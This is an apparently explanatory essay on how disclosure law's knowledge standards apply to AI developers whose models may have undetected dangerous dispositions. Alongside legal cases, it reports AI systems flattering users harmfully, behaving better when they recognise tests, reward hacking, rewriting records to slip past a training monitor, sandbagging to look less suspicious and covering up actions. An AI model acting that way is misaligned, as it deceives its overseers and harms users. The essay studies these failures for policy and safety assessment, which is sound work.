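# "Known or reasonably foreseeable" risk: what disclosure law asks of AI developers when a dangerous disposition may be undetectable

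## What do "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" mean, and what is a latent disposition?

Disclosure law requires companies to tell others about the risks of their products or business. For example, drug makers must list side effects, and publicly traded companies must tell investors what might hurt their profits. Legislatures have recently added disclosure duties for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, the companies that train these models and make them available to others.

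Disclosure laws usually require a company to report only the dangers it knows of or could reasonably foresee. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, from 2024, is typical. It would have required AI developers to disclose "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful disadvantage to people on grounds such as race, age or disability. The phrase is hard to apply to AI models because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. Engineers train the model on large amounts of text and human feedback, then test it to find out how it behaves. If the tests miss a tendency, the developer may not know about it.

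### A model with good test scores

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, retells a Bloomberg report that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and got them. OpenAI withdrew the update.

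OpenAI had run offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, and safety evaluations in high-risk domains. Expert testers had talked to the model, and a small number of real users had tried the new version in A/B tests so that OpenAI could compare their reactions. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, calls this testing fairly extensive and puts it at something like hundreds of signals. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. But no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

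This example isn't perfectly clean, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Still, the test results were good, and nobody had tested for the behavior that caused the harm.

Suppose that, on the day before the release, the law had required OpenAI to tell users about the risks of the update. Which risks it had to disclose would have depended on the standard of knowledge the law used.

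### The ladder of knowledge standards

The narrowest standard is actual knowledge, meaning what people in the company in fact know. In *Intel v. Sulyma*, a dispute over a time limit in federal pension law, the US Supreme Court held that a person must in fact be aware of a piece of information to have actual knowledge of it. According to SCOTUSblog's analysis, the term does not cover things the person merely should have learned. On this standard, OpenAI would have owed its users very little. It knew that sycophancy was a possible problem and that a few testers were uneasy, but not that the update would make the model markedly more sycophantic.

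Constructive knowledge is wider. The law treats a company as knowing what a reasonable company in its position would have known, and "reasonably foreseeable" normally signals a standard of this sort. For product warnings, the California Supreme Court in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) described the negligence test as what "a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known and warned about". So the question for OpenAI becomes whether a careful developer would have tested for sycophancy before releasing the model. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, states flatly that sycophancy was one of the most likely failures and not that hard to test for. If that is right, the law would treat OpenAI as knowing what the missing test would have shown, and OpenAI would have owed users a warning even though nobody at the company knew enough to write one.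 If careful developers in early 2025 did not generally run such tests, the law could treat OpenAI as not having known.

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it in May 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). From January 2027, the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires developers to tell the businesses that use their systems about "known" limitations and risks. It drops "reasonably foreseeable" from the developer's disclosure duty, which on a plain reading narrows that duty from constructive to actual knowledge.

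A knowable risk is one that someone could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, even if a reasonable company would not have discovered it. The court applied this standard in *Anderson*, where an electrician who had worked around asbestos at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976 sued the manufacturers for failing to warn him. He relied on strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The court allowed the manufacturers to present evidence that even people at the forefront of science could not have known that asbestos was dangerous at the concentrations their products gave off. It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn only if the risk was "known or knowable" in light of the best scientific and medical knowledge available when it made or distributed the product.

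To distinguish strict liability from negligence, the court imagined a manufacturer whose own tests give a reassuring result, contrary to what other scientists have found, and who therefore decides not to warn. That decision might be reasonable, in which case the manufacturer would not be liable for negligence, but it would still be strictly liable because the scientific community knew of the danger. OpenAI's good scores would not protect it from strict liability either. Users noticed the sycophancy just by talking to the model, so OpenAI could have discovered it with the science of the time.

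How much the two tests differ in practice is debatable. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result in *Anderson* but not the reasoning, thought the contrast between strict liability and negligence in warning cases was often "a distinction without a substantial difference", because under both the injured person recovers only if the manufacturer actually or constructively knew of the risk.

The strictest standard imposes liability regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Justice Broussard wrote separately in *Anderson* to point out that the ruling did not change this standard. California has a second route to strict liability, the consumer expectation test, under which a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal use. Under this test, he wrote, the injured person recovers whether or not the manufacturer knew or could have known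 of the problem. He cited a case about toxic shock syndrome from ordinary tampon use, in which the trial judge had rightly declined to tell the jury that the manufacturer had no duty to warn of unknowable dangers. If a court applied the same test to a chatbot, a person harmed by the GPT-4o update would not need to prove anything about OpenAI's evaluations.

A rule that imposes liability for unknowable risks determines who pays after harm occurs, but it doesn't help OpenAI decide what to disclose before release. The *Anderson* majority asked, "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" For that reason, a duty to disclose has to stop short of unknowable risks.

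### Foreseeing by thinking and foreseeing by testing

A company can find a danger "reasonably foreseeable" in two different ways. Its staff can work out what might go wrong from how they trained the model and what they have read about other models' failures, or they can run tests and see what does go wrong. Courts have not always distinguished the two. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court required the manufacturer to warn of dangers that reasonable foresight would reveal, and it measured that foresight by the manufacturer's standing as an expert and its duty to test the product, according to *Products Liability* (2014), an NYU Law course outline.

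OpenAI could foresee by reasoning alone that a chat model might flatter people, and it did. But it had to interact with the model to learn whether this particular GPT-4o update would do so, how strongly, and whether it would encourage someone who claimed to be starving herself to continue.

If "foreseeable" covers any risk a developer could anticipate just by thinking, then a great deal is foreseeable, because researchers and novelists have already imagined most of the ways a model could misbehave. A developer could then easily meet its duty by writing that its model may flatter, deceive or act in unexpected ways. That warning is true of every model on the market, so it helps nobody choose between them. The California Supreme Court worried about the same problem with ordinary products, reasoning that if any warning at all were enough to defeat liability, manufacturers would protect themselves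 with warnings too broad to be useful.

If "foreseeable" instead means discoverable by testing, the disclosure can be specific ("this version agrees with users who describe dangerous plans"), but its content depends on how much testing the developer should have done, which the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't specify. Testing can also reveal behaviour that nobody had thought of, so a risk can be foreseeable in either sense without being foreseeable in the other.

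### What a latent disposition is

A model has a latent disposition if it tends to act harmfully under some conditions but has not done so in the tests run so far. Judges in product law use a similar, older idea when they speak of a product's "dangerous propensities". One of the cases that the court reviewed in *Anderson* concerned a golf cart with a propensity to tip over when turning. The manufacturer had built the cart correctly, and it would have run perfectly for years on a straight path, but it had the tendency to tip all along.

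A disposition is different from a capability, which is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to. The earlier version of GPT-4o could presumably have produced the same flattering sentences for a user who asked it to play a sycophant. The update made the model more likely to produce them for people who hadn't asked for flattery. So a developer can know everything its model can do and still be wrong about what it will tend to do.

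It also differs from a bug in the ordinary sense of a coding mistake that a programmer can find and fix. OpenAI's software may have run exactly as its engineers wrote it. The model had picked up the behaviour in training, and there was no faulty line to repair, so OpenAI rolled back the update.

A dangerous disposition is a model's tendency to give harmful answers at some rate under certain conditions. A single harmful answer is only evidence of one, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same prompt can draw a harmful answer once and harmless answers on the next hundred tries. A model can also have the disposition before it has given any harmful answer, for example because nobody has yet tried the conditions that trigger one.

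Whether a disposition is latent depends on the evidence about the model, not on the model itself. GPT-4o's sycophancy stopped being latent when users began to complain about it, although nothing inside the model had changed. This matters because every legal standard except the strictest depends on what somebody knew or could have known.

### Three reasons for not knowing

A developer may not know about a disposition for any of three reasons. The disposition is *unexamined* if nobody looked for it, though an ordinary test would have found it. It is *findable with more effort* if the usual tests miss it but a longer, deeper or more expensive search would find it. It is *not findable today* if no existing method would reveal it, however much the developer spent.

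GPT-4o's sycophancy looks largely unexamined, if the LessWrong commentary is right that a test would have been easy to make. A later episode is closer to a case where the problem could be found with more effort. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations missed and that surfaced when staff used a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI then wrote new evaluations based on these failures, which suggests that longer and more realistic tests could have caught some of them earlier. There can be no confirmed current example of a disposition that is impossible to find today, because confirming it would mean finding it. The nearest historical parallel is what the asbestos manufacturers claimed about their product.

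The law may answer each situation differently. This is roughly how the four standards sort them:

| Why the developer did not know | Actual knowledge | Constructive knowledge | Knowable risk | Regardless of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexamined | No, unless it deliberately avoided finding out | Yes, if a reasonable company would have looked | Yes | Yes |
| Findable at a cost | No | Yes, if a reasonable company would have paid for the search | Yes | Yes |
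| Not findable today | No | No | No | Yes |

The table's "yes" answers under knowable risk are less settled than they look, because they assume that "knowable" includes whatever a test would have revealed. The court in *Anderson* referred both to dangers "known to the scientific community" and to risks that someone could discover by applying the scientific knowledge of the time. The difference hardly mattered for asbestos, which is one substance that many laboratories can study. But before a new AI model is released, no scientific community has experience with it, and often only the developer can run the tests. A court that looked only at published science might therefore call a disposition unknowable even if the developer could have found it with an afternoon of testing.

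The rows are also much easier to tell apart in hindsight. A developer's clean test results look the same whether the model has no harmful disposition, has one that a more extensive search would expose, or has one that no search would expose.

### Reporting and investigating

A duty to report requires a company to pass on information it has, or that the law treats it as having, while a duty to investigate requires it to get information it does not yet have.

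Colorado's 2024 act required a developer to report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general and the known users of its system. The developer had ninety days from when it discovered through its own testing that the system had caused or probably caused such discrimination, or from when it received a credible report from a business using the system. Because the duty depended on information reaching the developer, one that ran no tests and received no reports would have had nothing to report under this provision, however biased its system was.

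The EU's AI Act contains a duty of the other type, which applies even if the developer has not discovered or suspected any problem. *Article 9*, as reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires the provider (EU law's term for the developer) of a high-risk system to identify and analyse the system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The provider must also test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance.

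A duty to report can imply some duty to investigate. If the duty to report covers reasonably foreseeable risks, and a court reads "foreseeable" as "discoverable by reasonable testing", then a developer that did not test has failed to report something it should have known. A duty to investigate can name the tests before release. Under a duty to report, however, a judge may decide after somebody has been hurt which tests a reasonable developer would have run, and the developer has to guess beforehand which tests those will be.

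## Can a developer find a dangerous disposition before release?

To decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run, a judge has to know what those tests could have shown. The best result a developer can hope for is that the model does nothing harmful in a large number of tests.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the model has a fixed chance *p* of giving a harmful answer each time someone uses it, regardless of its earlier answers. The chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the model will give 100 harmless answers in a row about 90% of the time, so passing 100 trials is weak evidence against that rate of harmful answers.

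By the "rule of three," zero failures in *n* independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. If the true rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%, the cutoff statisticians usually use. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

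If 10,000 trials produce no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.03%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful answers a day. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't rule out 30,000. To lower the bound to one harmful answer a day, the developer would need about 300 million trials with no harmful answers, equal to three days of public use.

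Even the 0.03% bound is optimistic, because the 10,000 trials are often not independent. A developer might write 100 prompts and run each 100 times. If the harmful tendency depends on the situation in the prompt rather than the model's random choice of words, the developer has sampled only 100 situations, and the bound is closer to 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of use, or a million uses a day, consists of conversations the tests never include, such as month-long exchanges with someone who is ill. The model could fail in every one of them and still pass all 10,000 trials. Passing a trial also shows only that the model avoided the failures somebody checked for, which for the GPT-4o update did not include flattery.

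### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Few developers will run 300 million trials, so researchers have tried to learn more from each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer, instead of counting failures. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in 50,000 attempts will almost always look harmless to a tester who tries it once. But a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so researchers can calculate how likely a particular harmful text is without waiting for it to appear. For behaviour that can take many forms, they can estimate the probability by running the same prompt many times.

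In a large set of prompts, a few are usually much more dangerous than the rest, and those few determine whether the model fails once it has millions of users. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each prompt in a sample was to elicit a given behaviour, and found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the sample grows. They rescaled each probability as −log(−log *p*) and plotted the riskiest prompts' scores against the log of how rare such scores were in the sample. The points fell close to a straight line, which the researchers extended to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. The forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude, so a developer could use a thousand prompts to learn something about a million. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions.

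This improves on counting, but someone still has to name the behaviour before measuring it. The forecast also covers only more prompts of the same kind. If users bring a different kind of prompt, or if the model acts differently in tests than in use, the forecast is based on the wrong data.

### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes act differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied it with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). In an experimental training run, the share of tests in which the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before it answers) showed awareness of an evaluation rose from about 2% to 20.6%. The model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of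 the evaluation, and more when they made it less aware.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises one, and that it recognises a random 20.6% of them. Then about 7,940 of the 10,000 trials still count, and the bound rises from 30,000 harmful answers a day to about 38,000, which is a fairly small change. If the model recognises 99% of the tests, only 100 trials count and the bound is 3 million a day. If it recognises all of them, the trials put no limit on the failure rate.

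So it matters how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it, and nobody can measure that from the chain of thought. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview that it had little confidence that any leading model would give a complete and accurate picture of its own reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers therefore tried a method that doesn't depend on what the model writes. They identified patterns in the model's internal activity related to evaluation awareness, suppressed them and measured its behaviour again. Mythos Preview became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is some reassurance, but Anthropic acknowledged having no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a disposition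 that appears only when the model believes a situation is real. It also hadn't applied the method in its most realistic audits.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a later experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward, the score a model gets during training. The model learned to cheat to raise its score. On one set of coding tasks, it cheated significantly less when the prompt described the exercise as a test for cheating, and its reasoning often explained that not cheating was the desired behaviour. Before this training, the same description had made no significant difference to the model. A developer who used only the prompt that disclosed the test would have underestimated how much the training had changed the model.

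In August 2026 Anthropic warned that its models may recognise when they are being evaluated more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

Developers can avoid this problem by watching the model do real work. Anthropic lets its own staff use a new model before customers get it, and it describes the data from this pilot use as "inherently immune" to evaluation awareness. Staff mostly do ordinary work, so they seldom put the model in strange or extreme situations, but pilot use has still revealed behaviour that the tests missed. According to Anthropic, the most concerning behaviour in the early pilot of Mythos Preview appeared during internal use in complex settings, not in its evaluations. The model sometimes took reckless measures to get past an obstacle,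 and in rare cases early versions seemed to cover up what they had done. Anthropic found the disposition before general release, but only after giving the model to its own engineers, and it admitted that it hadn't known how much risk the model posed when it first deployed it internally.

### Audits with a known answer

An auditor can also examine how a developer made a model and what goes on inside it. To test such audits, researchers plant a disposition in a model and ask other people to find it.

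In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model ended up doing whatever it had learned that graders score highly, including things the researchers had never rewarded it for. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective or the training. Three had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers as a customer would, did not find it.

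An experiment with four teams is very small, and the fourth team may have failed because it was less lucky or less skilled. But the successful teams' methods included searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into concepts that people can recognise. Customers and outside testers normally can't do either, so a developer may be able to find a disposition that is nearly impossible for anyone else to find.

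*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too much to users. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked directly. The researchers built an AI agent to investigate the models and gave it different sets of tools. Some tools that did well on their own were little help to the agent. The most useful tools had other AI models write a wide variety of prompts, while tools for looking inside the model helped in some cases. This is somewhat at odds with the four-team experiment, where inside access looked decisive. One possible explanation is that the winning teams there could also search the training data.

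The *AuditBench* results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent found it more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and auditing was more difficult when a model had been trained more heavily against confessing. A developer can therefore infer little from the success rate on one group of planted behaviours about the success rate on another, and even less about the chance of finding a disposition that nobody planted.

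Anthropic ran a comparable check on the system that monitors its models during training. The monitor reliably flagged about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, cases in which a model games the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic then let Mythos Preview rewrite records of hacks that the monitor had caught, with up to 50 attempts at each and access to the monitor's reasoning. The rewriting brought about 40% of these hacks below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this setup unrealistically hard, since it does not train its models against the monitor. The 90% figure covers only kinds of cheating that the researchers already knew about.

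Auditors in these experiments with planted dispositions have good reason to think there is something to find, and the organisers can tell them whether their answer is right. A developer checking a new model doesn't know how many dispositions there are to find, if any, and has no answer to check its findings against.

Planted behaviours also differ in origin from those that arise unintentionally. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with training data that points towards it, and an auditor can search for that data. Anthropic lists ways in which misalignment, roughly behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions or that people would clearly object to, can arise without leaving such evidence. A model may pick it up from the text used in the first stage of training and keep it through the later stages, which Anthropic thinks is why Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests.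 Alternatively, every training example may look harmless, but the collection as a whole may be slightly unbalanced, so that the model learns the wrong lesson.

Natural dispositions could be easier to find in other respects, because nobody has designed them to be hard to catch, as researchers often do with planted ones. In April, Anthropic considered accidental misalignment of this sort unlikely to be strategic or covert at current capability levels. That may be right, but the experiments with planted behaviours can't confirm it.

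### How Anthropic argues from incomplete evidence

No developer can wait for proof, so it has to make a judgement from tests, audits and pilot use that all have gaps. Anthropic has published more of this reasoning than most. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, presented the first of its risk reports as practice for future obligations under the company's own safety policy. The reports ask how likely it is that a model, acting on its own, will do something that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. The rating has changed as follows:

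| Report | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

These ratings leave out many of the risks a user might care about. The pilot report expressly excluded sycophancy, so a model like the GPT-4o update could have received the same "very low" rating.

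In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) relied on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide what it was doing, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The first two claims support the third, because if a model with those limits had dangerous goals, somebody would probably have noticed.

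The argument that a model is too incompetent to cause a catastrophe gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) still described Opus 4.6 as sometimes able to do hours-long tasks but reliable only at a much smaller set of simpler ones. By April, Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview might be able to do everything its catastrophe scenarios required, given enough attempts and no monitoring. The company therefore mostly stopped counting on general incompetence and relied on the model's inability to act secretly and reliably on the first attempt.

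One of Anthropic's tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task along with a secret harmful one and checks whether a monitor catches it. When Opus 4 used extended reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. With long reasoning, Mythos Preview completed the secret task undetected in about 3.8% of cases, which is still low but up from approximately zero for earlier models. A model could also do badly on such a test on purpose. Anthropic thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. In a separate exercise, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good solutions and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

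Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents the argument in eight numbered claims. The first is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A commentary on LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, calls this claim the most important, because many of the later ones treat the absence of evidence for a disposition as evidence that it is absent. This inference is legitimate, but its strength depends on how likely the tests were to reveal the disposition.

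A hypothetical example shows how much a clean test result lowers the chance that a model has a certain dangerous disposition. If *h* is the chance before testing that the model has the disposition, and *d* is the chance that the tests would reveal it if it were there, then the chance after a clean result is *h*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *hd*). If *h* is 10% and *d* is 90%, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If *d* is only 20%, the chance falls to about 8%. If the model can hide the disposition completely, *d* is zero and the chance stays at 10%. Anthropic doesn't offer such figures, and in the pilot it wrote that it could not reach a consensus on a precise probability.

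The August argument separates known misalignment from two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment would appear in many kinds of situations, so testers should find it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies the chance that it exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent to get the expected harm. It considers severe, unknown, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, and it is less confident of this.

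thezvi objects that the narrow condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a disposition would count as context-dependent, yet it could affect almost all real use. If that's possible, the distinction offers much less comfort than it seems to, and evaluation awareness undermines both halves of the argument. Anthropic concedes part of this in its list of limitations, where it accepts that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

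In the same report, Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By thezvi's account, Anthropic believed that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. In the example's terms, the incidents were a reason to doubt *d* because Anthropic had taken a long time to notice them. thezvi would have called the risk "medium" but notes that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", so outsiders can see that Anthropic has become more worried but can't tell by how much.

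Outside review has helped only a little so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August argument and questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers could check whether Anthropic's written evidence supported its conclusion, but they had no means of searching the models for a disposition that Anthropic had missed.

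Anthropic also admits limits of this kind to investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

### Which dispositions are really out of reach?

If test trials resemble real use, a disposition that shows up in 1% of answers has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 independent trials. Somebody must also be checking for it. If a developer releases a model without noticing such a common tendency, the most likely reason is that it didn't run a suitable test, even though doing so would have taken little effort.

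If a disposition appears in one answer in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials for the same 95% chance of seeing it. With more effort, a developer could find most dispositions this rare, and most of those that appear only in long, realistic work or that an auditor can trace only through the training data. The effort can grow quickly. When Anthropic looked for past cases of Claude breaking into outside systems during tests, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, through roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no further case as serious. Searching old records for events is easier than searching a new model for tendencies, but the first scan still missed a case that could have been found.

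The dispositions most likely to be undetectable today are those with a very narrow trigger and those that a model can conceal. Anthropic accepts that a model with narrow, context-dependent misalignment could pass even hostile, high-stakes tests, because it would genuinely be behaving well in nearly all of them. For one exercise, the company built a model that introduced flaws into computer code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Single-session tests would not trigger this behaviour, however many a developer ran. Anthropic also describes a model that avoids detection by doing nothing suspicious for many months after release, although the company thinks its models up to Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to have followed such a strategy. A complete solution is also impossible in theory, because no general procedure can determine for every possible program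 whether it will ever behave in a given way.

The dispositions a developer can detect also change as its tools improve. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's automated auditor gained the ability to place a model in a working coding environment, with real tools and copies of the company's own code. A tendency that appears only in realistic coding sessions would have been much harder to find in its audits of earlier models. Whether a developer could have found such a tendency can therefore depend on the month it released the model.

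## When does a company count as knowing about a risk?

Even when a developer's tools can find a dangerous disposition, the result may reach only one engineer or sit in a log file that nobody opens. Because disclosure duties fall on the company, courts need rules about whose knowledge counts as the company's.

### Adding up what employees know

The basic American rule is that a company knows what its employees learn in the course of their work. It goes back to a 1909 railroad case, in which the Supreme Court let prosecutors charge corporations with "the knowledge and purposes of their agents". The law-review article *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that, under this rule, managers could divide up the work so that no single employee knew enough to make the company guilty.

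The best-known attempt to close this gap is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal regulations required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

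The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew within the scope of their jobs. If three employees each knew part of the reporting requirement and together knew all of it, then the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this allowed a conviction for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". The appeals court rejected the objection, reasoning that large companies split knowledge among departments and so can't claim innocence on the ground that nobody combined it.

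The conviction also required wilfulness, which the jury could find if the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, and there was plenty of evidence that it had been. One teller testified that a head teller had known the withdrawals were reportable and had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that he was a bookmaker. The jury therefore hardly needed to combine what different employees knew, so the case is weak evidence of what a court would do if no individual had understood the danger.

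Prosecutors and courts have not used the doctrine much since, and Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) describes it as appearing only sporadically in the case law. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis objects that the law applies one doctrine of knowledge to every corporation, even though what it means for a corporation to know something varies with its size and industry. An AI developer that stores millions of transcripts is very different from a bank branch with a few tellers.

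The doctrine could still matter to a developer. Suppose one engineer knows that a new model often tries to bypass access controls, a second knows that the test servers can reach the internet, and a third knows that next week's tests will reward breaking into computers. Together they know of a specific danger that none of them has noticed. But combining doubts doesn't produce knowledge, so the separate worries at OpenAI before the GPT-4o update would still have been only worries if someone had put them together. There are also no results to combine if nobody has run a test.

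### Wilful blindness

A company may also count as knowing about a risk if it arranged not to find out, which is called wilful blindness. The leading definition comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB. The fryer had no US patent markings because it was made for a foreign market. Pentalpha copied everything but the cosmetic features, then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its version, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring opinion.

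The court held that wilful blindness amounted to knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if it (1) believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and (2) takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of the risk but didn't. *Patently Unusual*, a commentary by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, treats the second element of wilful blindness as particularly important.

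The lower court had used a looser test, deliberate indifference to a known risk that a patent existed. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha but rejected that test, as National Law Review's *Actual Knowledge an Element of § 271(B) Inducement* reports. The Court objected that a company could count as knowing under the test even if it had not actively tried to avoid finding out.

Failing to research a risk is therefore not wilful blindness. A developer that never thought about sycophancy has no belief about it. A developer that sees a 10% chance of some hidden disposition has a belief, but 10% is hardly a "high probability". A developer that is fairly sure something is wrong but hasn't got round to testing has taken no deliberate action. All three may be negligent, but this matters for disclosure only if the duty extends to what the developer should have known.

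Auditors with only a customer's access can miss a hidden objective that the training data would help them find. If a developer strongly suspected such an objective and gave outside auditors only customer access so that they would report nothing, it would be treating them much as Pentalpha treated its lawyer. Proving this would be difficult, because developers also restrict access to protect trade secrets and security. It would also be difficult to prove why a developer dropped a planned test. Dropping it is a deliberate act, but the developer can usually point to the cost or a deadline.

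Wilful blindness can matter even where a statute covers only "known" risks. According to SCOTUSblog, the court in *Sulyma* left defendants free to argue that evidence of wilful blindness supports a finding of actual knowledge. If Colorado's courts read the state's new act the same way, a developer could not escape its disclosure duty by deliberately avoiding confirmation of a risk it already believed existed.

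### Ten working days to investigate

American consumer-product law attributes knowledge to companies much more readily. A manufacturer must immediately inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. Under section 1115.11 of the CPSC (2019) regulations, a company counts as having obtained this information once it reaches an employee who can reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance, even if no manager or lawyer has seen it.

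The same section also treats the company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care to check complaints and other reports, including whatever a reasonably quick investigation would have revealed. The regulations' examples of what a company should study include quality-control data, results from independent laboratories, lawsuits and customers' complaints.

CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* gives a company 24 hours to report reportable information, but allows it to investigate first if it is truly uncertain whether the information is reportable. Section 1115.14 normally allows ten days for the investigation, which the agency counts as working days. After that, the agency presumes that the company has received and considered everything a diligent investigation would have found, unless the company can show that it reasonably needed longer. The definition of a "knowing" violation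 in the CPSC (2013) rules on civil penalties also includes knowledge that a reasonable person would have had, so a company can't avoid a penalty just by showing that nobody knew.

A company can have a duty to report before anyone has been hurt and before it understands the fault, and it may deny in its report that the product is defective. One of the agency's examples is a garage fan that is supposed to clear carbon monoxide but doesn't run when the gas reaches a dangerous level. The fan is defective even though the cause of the failure is unknown. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could report that a model tends to encourage self-harm long before anyone knew which part of the training was responsible.

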